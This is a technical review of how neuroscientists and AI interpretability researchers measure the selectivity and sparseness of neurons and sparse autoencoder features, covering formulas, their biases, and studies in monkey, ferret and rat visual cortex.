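# Measuring how selective the features of AI models are, with methods from sensory neuroscience

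## Response matrices and the measures of selectivity and sparseness

Selectivity is how unevenly a cell or a model's internal element responds to different stimuli. A cell in the visual part of the brain is selective if it fires strongly at one photograph and hardly at all at the others, rather than about equally at all of them. Sensory neuroscientists measure this by presenting an animal with a fixed set of images, sounds or smells and counting the electrical impulses, or spikes, that each cell produces. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of AI models, similarly run a model on many images or texts and record how strongly an internal element activates on each. They often conclude that the element responds to a single thing, such as one person, one kind of object, or deception.

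A conclusion like that depends heavily on which of the several measures in use is behind it. A higher value means more selectivity on some measures and less on others. Subtracting a constant from every response changes some of the measures but not others, and nearly all of them depend on which stimuli the experimenter chose.

### The response matrix

The measures all start from a table with one row for each unit and one column for each stimulus. Each entry is the size of that unit's response to that stimulus. A *unit* is any single element whose response is measured, whether a brain cell, an artificial neuron or a learned feature. The *stimulus set* is the collection of images, sounds or texts that the columns represent. For a language model, it is the text corpus.

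Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) built a large response matrix in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*. They recorded the responses of 674 cells to the same 806 photographs in two macaque monkeys, in a high-level visual region that probably serves object recognition. Each entry is a mean firing rate over roughly ten showings, taken between 71 and 210 milliseconds after the image appeared. Their matrix has neurons as columns and images as rows, so a reader has to transpose it before comparing it with others. Zeros in the matrix need careful interpretation, because one spike in ten showings works out at 0.7 spikes per second, and a cell with a true rate below that will often appear silent.

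For an artificial neuron, the entry is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs, put through a simple function that often replaces negative values with zero. A zero is exact, and repeating the stimulus normally gives the same number. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and every unit has a value at every token. A researcher can make each token a column, or make each text a column and keep only the unit's largest value in it. This choice matters a lot, because a unit active on one token in a thousand, scattered at random, would be active in about 63% of thousand-token texts.

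Many artificial neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. This is the main reason interpretability researchers now often study the features of sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of the first. For example, a language model might represent each token at some layer as a list of 4,000 numbers. The encoder multiplies that list by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero, which gives a much longer list, with tens of thousands or even millions of entries, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then approximates the original 4,000 numbers by adding up fixed directions, one for each nonzero entry, each scaled by that entry. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total amount of activation, though some versions instead keep only the few largest entries. Each position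 in the long list is a *feature*, and its values across the corpus make up one row of a response matrix. Training does not specify what each feature should represent, so a person or another language model labels it afterwards, usually by reading the passages on which it is most active.

The idea comes from neuroscience. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) describes a 1996 model by Bruno Olshausen and David Field that makes the same trade-off between few active elements and low reconstruction error. When trained on natural images, the model learned elements that resemble the preferred patterns of simple cells in primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision.

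Each row shows how one unit's responses are spread over the stimuli. If most of the response falls on a few stimuli, the unit has high *lifetime sparseness*. Each column shows how the response to one stimulus is spread over the units. If a few units account for most of it, the response has high *population sparseness*. Foldiak and Endres find the term "lifetime sparseness" somewhat confusing and prefer "selectivity", which is reasonable, though both terms are now widely used.

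Both readings are limited by the sample they are based on. Lehky and colleagues would have missed any cell that had no spontaneous activity and didn't fire at any image shown while the electrode advanced, and these would be the most selective cells. They expected few such cells because the distribution of selectivities in their data had a single peak and no upturn at the high end.

### Response fraction

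The simplest number to take from a row is the response fraction, the share of the n stimuli that drive the unit above a threshold:

f = (number of stimuli with a response above the threshold) / n

Researchers who study sparse autoencoders call f, the fraction of inputs that activate a feature, the feature's density. A selective unit has a low f. Some researchers instead report the fraction of inputs that leave a unit silent, which rises with selectivity. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* (2017), for example, reports this fraction for each unit of a deep network shown 2,000 photographs.

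The weakness of counting the stimuli a unit responds to is that the count depends on the threshold for a response. For *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, Reilly, Goodwin and colleagues (2024) played 519 recorded mouse calls to anaesthetised mice while recording 46 units in the auditory cortex. With the threshold at half of a unit's peak response, the median unit responded to 17 calls, about 3%. With the threshold at a quarter of the peak, it responded to 79, about 15%. The threshold also affected the comparison with synthetic copies of the calls. At the higher threshold, the median was 17 natural calls against 10 synthetic ones, but at the lower threshold the medians were nearly equal, at 79 and 81.

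Other laboratories use different criteria for a response. Yaksi, Judkewitz and Friedrich (2007), in *Topological Reorganization of Odor Representations in the Olfactory Bulb*, counted a response when a cell's activity during an odour differed significantly from its spontaneous activity. By that criterion, output cells in the zebrafish olfactory bulb, the first brain area to process smell, responded on average to 2.7 of 16 odours, and local interneurons to 4.1. The difference between the two cell types was similar under a looser criterion, so it is more believable than either count. Wienisch and Murthy (2016), in *Population imaging at subcellular resolution supports specific and local inhibition*, measured fluorescence in mouse cells and found that real responses overlap so much with noise that any hard threshold misses a good part of them.

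Sparse autoencoder features only partly avoid the problem of choosing a threshold. Most of their entries in the response matrix are exactly zero, so zero is the natural threshold. But that threshold gives a very weak activation the same weight as the strongest one in the corpus, and a feature's label is usually based on its strongest activations.

### Measures for graded responses

To avoid the threshold one can use the sizes of the responses. The neuroscientists Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls introduced the ratio

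a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

where r runs over the unit's responses to the n stimuli. If all responses are equal, the top and the bottom of the fraction are equal and a is 1. If only one stimulus drives the unit, a is 1/n. So a low value means a selective unit, and Foldiak and Endres accordingly describe a as a measure of density or breadth of tuning. They add a useful landmark: responses that follow an exponential distribution, as those of sensory neurons to natural stimuli roughly do, give 0.5.

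For an on-off unit, which responds either at one fixed level or not at all, a is the response fraction. If the unit responds at level L to a fraction f of the stimuli, the mean is fL and the mean of the squares is fL². The ratio is then f²L²/fL², which is f.

Most people want a number that rises with selectivity and fills the range from 0 to 1. William Vinje and Jack Gallant supplied it:

S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

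The denominator is the largest value that 1 − a can reach, since a can't fall below 1/n when responses are non-negative. With five stimuli, it is 0.8. Dividing by it makes S range from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every stimulus, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. The same formula applies to a column of the response matrix, with the number of units in place of n, and Reilly and colleagues use it both ways. It also applies unchanged to artificial units. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* (2024) uses it on the units of a model of visual motion processing.

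Some papers omit the correction. For example, *Inhibition in the auditory brainstem enhances signal representation and regulates gain* (Keine, Rübsamen and Englitz, 2016) reports 1 − a. Omitting the correction makes almost no difference with thousands of data points, but a noticeable difference with five.

Lifetime sparseness scales can also run in opposite directions, which is a worse source of confusion. Yaksi and colleagues give a cell the value 1 when only one odour excites it. Wienisch and Murthy, who studied the same part of the brain in another species, use the same name for a measure that is close to 1 when all odours drive the cell about equally. Readers therefore need the formula to interpret a lifetime sparseness of 0.9.

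Two older statistics look at the shape of the whole distribution of responses. With m for the mean and σ for the standard deviation,

skewness = mean of ((r − m)/σ)³

kurtosis = mean of ((r − m)/σ)⁴ − 3

Skewness is positive when the long tail lies on the side of large responses. Kurtosis is large when a few values lie very far from the mean. Subtracting 3 gives a normal distribution a kurtosis of zero, but some papers omit this step.

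As a measure of selectivity, kurtosis doesn't distinguish rare high responses from rare low ones, because it raises deviations from the mean to the fourth power. An on-off unit that is active on one stimulus in a hundred has a kurtosis of about 95, and so does a unit that is active on ninety-nine in a hundred. Skewness does separate the two, at about +9.8 and −9.8. Keine and colleagues object that a neuron that is rarely silent also scores high on kurtosis, and say that they include the measure for historical reference. Foldiak and Endres had a broader doubt in 2008, when kurtosis had a track record only with model neurons that can take negative values. They thought it unclear whether it suited real firing rates, which can't be negative. Lehky and colleagues still used it on real firing rates in 2011.

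The number of stimuli also limits how high kurtosis can be. A unit that responds to exactly one of n stimuli has the maximum kurtosis, n²/(n − 1) − 6, or roughly n − 5. *Inhibition benefits neural system identification* (2026) measures the kurtosis of model units on 79 test images, so no unit there can score above about 74, however selective it is. With 806 images, the maximum is about 801.

| Measure | One stimulus of n drives the unit | All stimuli drive it equally | Effect of adding a constant to every response |
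|---|---|---|---|
| Response fraction f | 1/n | 1 | depends on the threshold |
| Treves-Rolls a | 1/n | 1 | rises towards 1 |
| Vinje-Gallant S | 1 | 0 | falls towards 0 |
| Kurtosis | about n − 5 | undefined | none |
| Skewness | about √n | undefined | none |

(The second column assumes zero response to the other stimuli. The last assumes a positive constant and some variation in the responses.)

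### Baselines and noise

If a unit responds to five stimuli with 10, 2, 2, 2 and 2, the mean response is 3.6, its square is 12.96, and the mean of the squared responses is 23.2. So a is 12.96/23.2, or 0.56, and S is 0.44/0.8, or 0.55, a middling score. But if 2 is the rate at which the unit fires when nothing is on the screen, subtracting it leaves responses of 8, 0, 0, 0 and 0, for which S is exactly 1. The unit is therefore moderately or perfectly selective depending on whether the baseline is subtracted. Subtracting it does not change the skewness, which is 1.5, or the kurtosis, which is 0.25.

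Multiplying all the responses by a constant, by contrast, doesn't change S, because the constant cancels. Keine and colleagues showed both effects in data from the auditory brainstem of gerbils. They recorded the input and output of 34 single cells and found that 1 − a, here calculated over time, rose from 0.22 at the input to 0.31 at the output. They then removed spikes from the input spike trains by computer until the average rate matched that of the real output. Removing a fixed proportion of the spikes at every moment didn't change the sparseness. Removing a fixed number raised it by 0.24, a larger increase than in the real cells. So two units can differ in S only because one has a higher baseline response, even if the same stimuli drive both.

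Subtracting the baseline can make some responses negative, but the formula requires responses of zero or more. For example, two responses of 3 and −3 average to zero, which makes *a* equal to 0 and *S* equal to 2, above the scale's maximum of 1. Yaksi and colleagues avoid this problem by computing sparseness on excitatory responses only. The same problem arises with artificial neurons whose activations can be negative.

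Noise also affects S. Ito, Joana and colleagues (2022), in *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, warn that their measure is related to stimulus preference but not determined by it alone. They computed S for cells in the primary visual cortex of monkeys from spike counts in 100-millisecond windows, one for each time the eyes came to rest. If a cell has no stimulus preference and its spike counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and therefore variance λ, then a is λ/(λ + 1) and S is about 1/(1 + λ). At an average of one spike per window, this unselective cell would score 0.5. Averaging over twenty repetitions of each stimulus first would lower the score to about 0.05. Scores from single presentations are therefore hard to compare with scores from averages, and it is harder still to compare either with scores from an artificial network, which has no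 trial-to-trial noise.

### Added stimuli and rare features

Dividing by (1 − 1/n) fixes the ends of the scale at 0 and 1, but S still depends on the stimulus set. For an on-off unit that is active on 5 of 10 images, a is 0.5 and S is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Adding 90 images that leave the unit silent lowers a to 0.05 and raises S to 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, although the unit has not changed.

In general, adding silent stimuli until the set has n′ members instead of n multiplies a by n/n′, for graded responses as well as on-off ones. An experimenter can therefore push the S of any unit as close to 1 as they like by adding enough silent stimuli. The correction also makes S depend slightly on the number of stimuli. For example, showing the original ten images twice and counting them as twenty stimuli lowers S from 0.56 to 0.53.

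Graham writes in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning* that sparseness "is always sparseness for some set of inputs". A cell's measured selectivity also depends on how the inputs are presented. Ito and colleagues showed monkeys the same scenes in two ways, first as a sudden flash and then while the monkeys explored them with their own eye movements. Cells in the upper layers of the cortex had a higher S in the second condition, and the difference remained when the researchers matched the contrast of the image patches.

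S barely distinguishes between very sparse features, which is a problem for sparse autoencoders. In a corpus of ten million tokens, an on-off feature active on one token in ten thousand has an S of 0.9999, and one active on one token in a million has an S of 0.999999. The second feature is a hundred times rarer, but both scores round to 1 at three decimal places. The problem remains when activations vary in size, because a can never exceed the fraction of nonzero responses, so uneven activations only raise S.

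Researchers therefore use the logarithm of the response fraction, which in base 10 is −4 for the first feature and −6 for the second. The corpus must be large enough for each feature to appear at least once, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In a sample of one million tokens, a feature with a true rate of one in a million has a 37% chance of never appearing. Kurtosis would also separate the two features, at about ten thousand and one million, but for on-off units it depends only on the response fraction and so adds no information.

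### Precision and sensitivity

The measures so far use no information about what the stimuli are, so shuffling the columns of the matrix leaves the value for every row unchanged. A feature that is active on five passages about one bridge gets the same score as a feature that is active on five passages about tax law, penguins, chess, knitting and malaria, if the response sizes match. Both features can have high lifetime sparseness, but only the first could be *monosemantic*, meaning that it responds to one concept.

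Testing a label requires comparing a unit's activity with the presence of the labelled concept, mainly using two measures. *Precision* is the share of the inputs activating the unit that contain the concept. *Sensitivity*, also known as recall, is the share of the inputs containing the concept that activate the unit. A feature can easily score high on one and low on the other. For example, a feature that is active only on insults in French has perfect precision but poor sensitivity as a detector of insults. Indices such as the class selectivity index also use categories, but they compare a unit's response to one category with its response to the others.

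Interpretability papers often call precision "specificity", but in medical statistics specificity is the share of concept-free inputs on which the unit is inactive. Suppose a corpus has a million texts, 1,000 of which contain the concept, and a feature is active on 900 of those and on 900 others. Its sensitivity is 90% and its precision is 50%, so the label is wrong for half the texts on which the feature is active. Its specificity in the medical sense is 99.9%, because it is inactive on nearly all of the 999,000 texts without the concept. A reader who confuses the two meanings will think a mediocre feature is close to perfect.

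Precision, like S, depends on the stimulus set. If we test the same feature on 1,000 texts with the concept and only 1,000 without it, the expected number of false activations falls from 900 to about one, which raises precision to 99.9%. Sensitivity doesn't depend on the proportion of texts that contain the concept, but it does depend on which examples of the concept are in the set.

A simple identity ties the two quantities to the response fraction. Let b be the share of inputs that contain the concept. Both sides of

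precision × f = sensitivity × b

give the share of all inputs that contain the concept and also activate the unit. In the example each side is 0.0009. Since precision can't exceed 1, sensitivity can't exceed f/b. A feature active on one text in a million, with a label that applies to one text in a thousand, finds at most 0.1% of the cases. Its lifetime sparseness is about as high as the scale allows, and its precision may be perfect, but as a detector it is close to useless.

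### Rows against columns

For on-off responses, the average response fraction over the rows equals the average over the columns, because both are the number of active entries divided by the total number of entries. This is arithmetic, so it holds for any brain or network.

It also tells very little about individual units. These are three matrices of four units by four stimuli, each with four active entries out of sixteen:

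| Arrangement | Response fraction of each row | Response fraction of each column |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit has its own stimulus | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| One unit is always on, three never | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| All units are on for the same stimulus | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

All the averages are ¼. In the second arrangement, every stimulus gets a sparse response, but no unit distinguishes between stimuli. In the third, every unit is selective, but the population cannot tell the other three stimuli apart. Foldiak and Endres use the third case to argue that, during learning, a penalty that makes each unit selective doesn't by itself produce a sparse code, since the units might all respond in the same way. The requirement of accurate reconstruction has to rule that out.

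Some sparse autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active on each token. If the dictionary has 32,000 features and exactly 32 are active on each token, every column (token) has a response fraction of one in a thousand, so the average across rows (features) must also be one in a thousand. But one feature can be active on a tenth of all tokens and another on one in a million. The number of features active on each token therefore doesn't determine how selective any particular feature is.

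For graded responses, even the averages can differ. Foldiak and Endres point out that the equality holds for measures that are linear in the responses, which a, S and kurtosis are not. Suppose unit A responds to two stimuli with 20 and 10, and unit B responds with 2 and 1. Along each row S is 0.2, so neither unit is very selective. Down each column S is 0.80, but the population looks sparse only because A responds ten times as strongly as B. Lehky and colleagues call a system *ergodic* when its row and column statistics match. Their monkey cells were not ergodic, mainly because the cells differed in the range of their firing rates.

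One could divide each row by its own maximum before computing population sparseness. In the example, both units then respond with 1 and 0.5, lifetime sparseness stays at 0.2, and population sparseness drops from 0.80 to zero. For brain cells this might be a mistake, because differences in firing rate are real and downstream cells receive them. For sparse autoencoder features the scale is partly a convention, because doubling a feature's activation and halving the length of its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Comparing the population sparseness of two dictionaries therefore requires knowing how each was scaled.

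## Visual cortex: lifetime and population sparseness measured separately

An electrode that records one cell at a time fills in one row of the response matrix. Filling in a column requires the responses of many cells to the same image, so neuroscientists who worked this way could measure lifetime sparseness fairly easily but could hardly measure population sparseness at all. Many of them used lifetime sparseness as a substitute, although the theory they wanted to test, sparse coding, is mainly about population sparseness. It holds that the visual cortex represents each image with a small share of its cells, which would save energy and let a memory store more patterns.

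### Artificial image codes

In 2001 Ben Willmore and David Tolhurst checked the assumption on artificial image codes, for which every row and every column is available. Each code is a bank of filters, which are small patterns of light and dark. A filter's response to a patch of a photograph is the sum of the patch's pixels, weighted by the filter's pattern. Some of the codes they compared used Gabor-like filters, short striped patches that resemble the preferred patterns of simple cells. Another used principal components, which are ordered so that each captures as much as possible of the variation left by the earlier ones. In natural photographs the first few components are broad gradients that capture most of the variation, and the later ones are fine patterns that capture very little.

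Willmore and Tolhurst computed the lifetime kurtosis of the units in each code. They also measured population sparseness using kurtosis across units, the Treves-Rolls ratio, and "activity sparseness", the share of units that are inactive. The three population measures agreed closely, but lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with them. The Gabor-like codes, which have high lifetime kurtosis and are therefore regarded as sparse, had rather low population sparseness. Principal components had the highest population sparseness, which was unexpected given the theory.

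An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a thousand units respond to a thousand patches, and the responses to any one patch follow a normal distribution around zero. The standard deviation is 1 for nine patches in ten and 10 for the rest, which have much more contrast. Each unit then has a lifetime kurtosis of about 22, because it gives small responses to most patches and occasionally a much larger one. But all the units give their large responses to the same patches. The responses to any single patch are normally distributed across the units, so the population kurtosis is zero.

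Transposing the matrix gives the opposite case, in which nine units in ten have a standard deviation of 1 on every patch and one unit in ten has a standard deviation of 10. Lifetime kurtosis is zero and population kurtosis is about 22.

Gabor-like filters tend towards the first case, since a patch of busy texture drives many of them at once and blank sky drives almost none. Principal components tend towards the second. The same few components, which capture most of the variation, give the large responses to nearly every patch, so each column looks sparse.

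The exact ranking of the codes is less certain than the lack of correlation. In *A comparison of natural-image-based models of simple-cell coding*, Willmore, Watters and Tolhurst compared principal components with the code learned by Olshausen and Field's model. They found that common ways of preparing the photographs, such as taking logarithms of the pixel values, strongly affected the sparseness of both. Small filters also scored as sparser than large ones. After they controlled for these factors, the Olshausen-Field code was somewhat sparser than principal components, but by less than they had expected.

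### Three assumptions tested in monkeys

Ten years later, Willmore, James Mazer and Jack Gallant studied the question in real cells. They recorded responses to natural images in macaque V1 (the primary visual cortex) and the later areas V2 and V4, to examine three assumptions that theorists and experimenters had been making about sparse codes.

A code with high lifetime sparseness doesn't necessarily use few spikes, because the sparseness measure S ignores the overall scale of a cell's responses. If two cells each respond to one image in twenty, one at 100 spikes per second and the other at 2, they have the same S, but the first uses fifty times as many spikes. Any argument that a code saves energy therefore has to include the mean firing rate as well.

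Willmore, Mazer and Gallant showed that lifetime and population sparseness need not be correlated, in agreement with the 2001 result. This contradicted another assumption, that codes with high lifetime sparseness also have high population sparseness.

The last idea was that the brain maximises lifetime sparseness. If each stage of processing increased it, cells in V4 should score higher than cells in V1, but lifetime sparseness did not increase from one area to the next. Firing rates during a demanding visual task were also higher than theoretical estimates based on the brain's energy supply. In all three areas, the responses came close to an exponential distribution, for which S is about 0.5. Among all distributions of non-negative responses with a given mean, the exponential has the highest entropy, so a cell with a limited average firing rate can potentially convey the most information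 if its responses follow that distribution. The three researchers therefore suggested that cells maximise information within the limits of their energy supply.

This third test is less direct than the other two. A flat trend from V1 to V4 is evidence against the idea that every stage makes the code sparser, but it doesn't show what any single area optimises.

### Spike counts in the ferret

In theory, the cells in an ideal sparse code fire rarely but reliably. Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009), in *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, looked for such cells by flashing natural scenes at anaesthetised ferrets. Of 89 neurons, 12 responded to fewer than 5% of the images, while half responded to more than 25%. So ferret V1 contains some highly selective cells, but the typical cell is quite unselective.

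Repeated presentations of the same images showed that response variability exaggerated the sparseness scores, as expected from the effect of noise on S.

The size of the effect depends on the counting window and the firing rate. With F for the Fano factor (the variance of the count divided by its mean, which is 1 for a Poisson process), the earlier result for an unselective cell with a mean count of λ spikes per window becomes

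S ≈ F / (F + λ)

The median firing rate in the ferrets was 4.1 spikes per second. At that rate, a completely unselective Poisson cell would get these scores:

| Counting window | Mean count λ | S |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0.041 | 0.96 |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 500 milliseconds | 2.05 | 0.33 |
| 1 second | 4.1 | 0.20 |

Every row describes the same cell, measured with a different window. Halving the firing rate has the same effect as halving the window. In the ferrets, the Fano factor was lower for natural images than for moving gratings, so at the same firing rate the inflation is smaller for natural images, though still present.

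A large response is also less informative than it looks if noise grows with the response, because another cell then has more trouble telling strong responses apart. In the talk *Is the code in ferret V1 a 'sparse code'?*, Tolhurst (2006) replotted the ferret responses on a scale of equally discriminable steps, and the kurtosis fell a great deal. If the variance of a response is proportional to its mean, for example, taking the square root makes the noise roughly equal at all response levels. For exponentially distributed responses, this removes most of the long tail and lowers the kurtosis from 6 to about 0.25.

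Tolhurst and colleagues also found that the cells' responses to moving gratings explained about 67% of the variance in sparseness scores between cells. A cell's score on natural scenes was therefore largely a by-product of its ordinary tuning. Spike timing didn't support the idea of a rare but reliable code either, because the delay before the first spike varied more between repeats of one image than between different images.

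It is less clear whether this generalises beyond flashed pictures. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* calls the ferret case still debatable for that reason, and cites evidence from cats and monkeys that responses become sparser when natural scenes fill more of the visual field. Similarly, Ito and colleagues found that cells in monkeys scored higher when the animals explored a scene themselves.

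### Reference values

Even a carefully measured S of 0.6 is hard to interpret on its own. Experimenters kept reporting high sparseness in V1, but they could not tell whether the cortex was actively making its responses sparse or whether its cells were merely selective, and therefore quiet much of the time anyway. *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (Berkes, White and Fiser, 2009) avoided the need for a reference value by comparing animals in conditions for which sparse coding predicts whether sparseness should rise or fall.

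The first prediction was that sparseness would increase as a young animal's visual system adapts to the world. In their own sparse coding model, with 48 units trained on small image patches, lifetime S, population S and activity sparseness all increased during training. They then recorded from the visual cortex of 15 ferrets, aged from eye opening at about 29 days to adulthood, while the animals watched scenes from a movie. All three measures fell with age, with rank correlations of −0.65, −0.75 and −0.79.

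The second prediction was that light anaesthesia should make V1 less sparse, because it is thought to disrupt the connections that let active neurons suppress others, while leaving the input from the eyes mostly intact. A sparse code needs such connections to select its active units. Suppose two units must together account for an input of 2, where the first contributes its activity x₁ and the second contributes 1.3 times its activity x₂. The network could set x₁ to 2 and x₂ to zero, or x₂ to 1.54 and x₁ to zero, or use any mixture of the two. To settle on one of the two sparse solutions, one unit must suppress the other. When Berkes and colleagues weakened the suppressive connections in their model, every measure of sparseness fell.

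In three rats, with 39 recorded units in all, sparseness rose rather than fell on all three measures as the concentration of the anaesthetic isoflurane increased. Berkes and colleagues concluded that the high sparseness values in earlier reports were probably a side effect of selectivity, or an overestimate caused by anaesthesia, which most of those experiments had used.

A drop in the overall firing rate under anaesthesia weakens the rat result. Berkes and colleagues counted spikes in 25-millisecond bins, and in bins that short, a lower rate alone raises the lifetime score, as in the ferret calculation above. They accept that S responds to such shifts in rate and consider this appropriate, because the arguments for sparse coding are partly about the energy that spikes use. This is a fair defence of S as a measure of how sparingly cells fire, but it doesn't show how much of the increase reflects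 a change in what the cells respond to.

*Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (Zylberberg and DeWeese, 2013) responded directly to the ferret result by showing that a sparse coding model need not become sparser as it learns. In their model, SAILnet, each unit fires when its input exceeds a threshold, which adjusts until the unit's average firing rate reaches a fixed target. Units also learn to inhibit one another. If the simulation starts with high thresholds and strong inhibition, the untrained network fires below its target rate, and sparseness falls during training. If it starts with low thresholds and weak inhibition, sparseness rises. Both versions end with similar sparseness, and their learned filters match 250 receptive fields from macaque V1 equally well.

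They also got both trends from Olshausen and Field's original model by changing only the size of the random numbers in its initial patterns. When these patterns are small, the model needs large activations to rebuild an image. The penalty on activation then switches off units that contribute little, so the early responses are very sparse. As the patterns grow, more units can stay active despite the penalty.

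This convincingly answers the developmental argument, because it shows that the direction of the trend is better evidence of the starting point than of what the system optimises. It answers the rest less well. Zylberberg and DeWeese concede that the difference between awake and anaesthetised cortex may be a further problem for sparse coding models, as may another finding from the ferrets, that statistical dependencies between cells grew with age. Those dependencies also affect measurement, because lifetime and population sparseness are guaranteed to have the same average only when units respond independently.

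### Imaging a thousand cells at once

In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured population sparseness directly by recording many cells at once in two awake macaques. They gave the cells a protein that fluoresces when calcium enters an active cell, then used a laser microscope to track 1,225 cells in one animal and 982 in the other. Each group of cells came from a patch of cortex less than a millimetre across. The monkeys saw 2,250 natural images, each at least three times.

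The researchers counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of the cell's peak response. On average, an image evoked a strong response in 6.0 of the 1,225 cells (0.49%) in the first monkey and 4.1 of the 982 cells (0.42%) in the second. Many cells had very specific preferences. One responded best when the lower rim of a cat's eye fell on the small part of the visual field that the cell responds to.

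Tang and colleagues also report that the average cell responded strongly to 0.49% of the images in one monkey and 0.41% in the other, and they present this as the first direct evidence that population and lifetime sparseness are comparable. But the average fraction of images per cell always equals the average fraction of cells per image, apart from rounding, when both are calculated from the same matrix of responses, so the agreement isn't evidence about the cortex.

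The 0.5% figure is a real finding, and roughly ten times sparser than earlier work had implied. Several things explain the gap. Cells in this layer are small and tightly packed, so it is hard to isolate one with an electrode for the hours needed to show thousands of images. Classical single-cell recordings also favoured highly responsive cells, as Zhu, Stevenson and colleagues (2013) note in *Sparse coding model captures V1 population response statistics to natural movies*. Imaging captures nearly every cell in view that responds to at least one image, but leaves out cells that respond to none.

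Part of the gap probably comes from the measure. As an experimenter adds images, a cell's peak response tends to rise, so a smaller share of images produces responses above half of the peak. For a cell with exponentially distributed responses, the expected share is about 0.89/√n, or roughly 9% with 100 images but only 1.9% with 2,250, although S is about 0.5 in both cases. An unremarkable cell would therefore look very sparse in this experiment. The monkeys' cells still seem to have been sparser than an exponential distribution predicts, because the measured share is about a quarter of 1.9%.

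Tang and colleagues had a good reason not to report S, which is sensitive to errors in weak responses and in the baseline. Their calcium signal misses or distorts responses below about 10 spikes per second. But their choice has led to a misreading. Ito and colleagues quote the lifetime figures as 0.49 and 0.41, without the percent signs, and describe them as "somewhat lower" than their own values of S, a difference they attribute partly to image size. The two measures use different scales, and a more selective cell has a lower percentage but a higher S. A cell that responds equally to 0.49% of the images and not at all to the rest has an S of 0.995.

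Responses below half of the peak also carry information, which a count of strong responses leaves out. Tang and colleagues trained a simple decoder to identify which of 2,250 images a monkey had just seen. Using all the responses, it was right 54% of the time in one monkey and 38% in the other, where guessing would give 0.04%. With all but the strongest 0.5% of responses set to zero, it was still right 28% and 21% of the time. But to get within 1% of full performance, it needed the top 40% of responses in one monkey and the top 30% in the other.

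### Pseudosparse codes

Principal components scored high on population sparseness because the same few units dominated every column. Something similar might happen in real cortex. If exactly one of a hundred cells fires for each image, population S is 1 whether the same cell fires every time or a different one does.

Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, call a code pseudosparse if it looks sparse only because the same cells dominate the response to every image. Their index for detecting this is the average correlation between the population's responses to two images, taken over all pairs of images. In the example, the index is 1 when the same cell always fires and about −0.01, effectively zero, when a different cell fires each time.

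They then computed the index for 15 sets of recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex, and it ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. For 66 units in one monkey's V1, it was 0.78 for both photographs and striped gratings. The units' average responses to the two kinds of image were also nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.987, so a unit that fired a lot for gratings also fired a lot for photographs.

If each cell's response is a fixed level plus a part that varies independently from image to image, the index is roughly the share of the variance within a column that comes from the fixed levels. A value of 0.78 then means that nearly four fifths of the variance between cells would be there whatever the monkey was looking at. In a simulation by Lehky and colleagues, the main cause of the high index was variation between cells in spontaneous activity. Removing that variation lowered the index from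 0.74 to 0.33, and a more varied set of stimuli lowered it further.

There is some evidence that the index tracks something useful, because it differs between two brain areas in a way that fits what they are thought to do. For shapes, it was lower in the anterior inferotemporal cortex, an area associated with object recognition, than in the lateral intraparietal area (0.82 against 0.98). For stimulus location, it was higher in the anterior inferotemporal cortex (0.94 against 0.59). However, each comparison used only eight stimuli.

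But a high index doesn't by itself show that a population carries little information. In the earlier example of a hundred cells, a different cell adds 8 spikes per second for each image. Giving each cell its own fixed baseline between 0 and 14 spikes per second raises the index from about zero to about 0.96. If the baselines are known and add no noise, a decoder can subtract them and still identify every image. Real spike counts become noisier as rates rise, so some information would be lost, but the index doesn't measure how much.

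Lehky and colleagues warn against subtracting each cell's mean response over all the stimuli before computing the index, which forces the result close to zero whether or not the code is sparse. Subtracting the cell's response to a blank screen would avoid this problem, because that baseline need not equal the cell's mean response to the stimuli.

Tang and colleagues did measure change from a blank-screen baseline, which helps to reconcile their results with the high indices. They also compared each cell's responses with its own peak, and found that most cells responded strongly to only a few images. A handful of permanently active cells can't produce that pattern. The strong, stimulus-driven part of V1 activity may well be sparse in the intended sense even though raw firing rates remain highly correlated from one image to the next.

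The index can be misleading when units can have negative responses. Principal components are a very clear example of the same units dominating every column, but their positive and negative responses cancel out over many pairs of images, so the average correlation is near zero. To detect the problem, one would have to compute the index on the absolute values of the responses.

### Biases and their direction

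Some of these biases make responses look sparser than they are, and others make them look less sparse, so readers can't apply a single correction to published scores.

| Condition | Effect on the score | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Different counting window | Changes lifetime sparseness; with single presentations, shorter windows raise it | Zylberberg and DeWeese |
| Higher threshold for a response | Raises activity sparseness | Zylberberg and DeWeese |
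| Variable responses to the same image | Raises lifetime sparseness | Tolhurst and colleagues |
| Constant added to all firing rates | Lowers S | Berkes and colleagues |
| Anaesthesia | Raises lifetime and population sparseness in rat V1 | Berkes and colleagues |
| Several cells summed on one electrode | Lowers lifetime and population sparseness | Berkes and colleagues |
| Electrodes that favour responsive cells | Probably lowers estimates of sparseness | Zhu and colleagues |
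| Weak responses missing from a calcium signal | Makes S unreliable | Tang and colleagues |
| Preprocessed images, smaller filters | Preprocessing changes the score; smaller filters raise it for principal components | Willmore and colleagues |
| Few cells in the sample | Lowers population kurtosis (from 2.2 with 66 units to −0.7 with 10, for gratings) | Lehky and colleagues |
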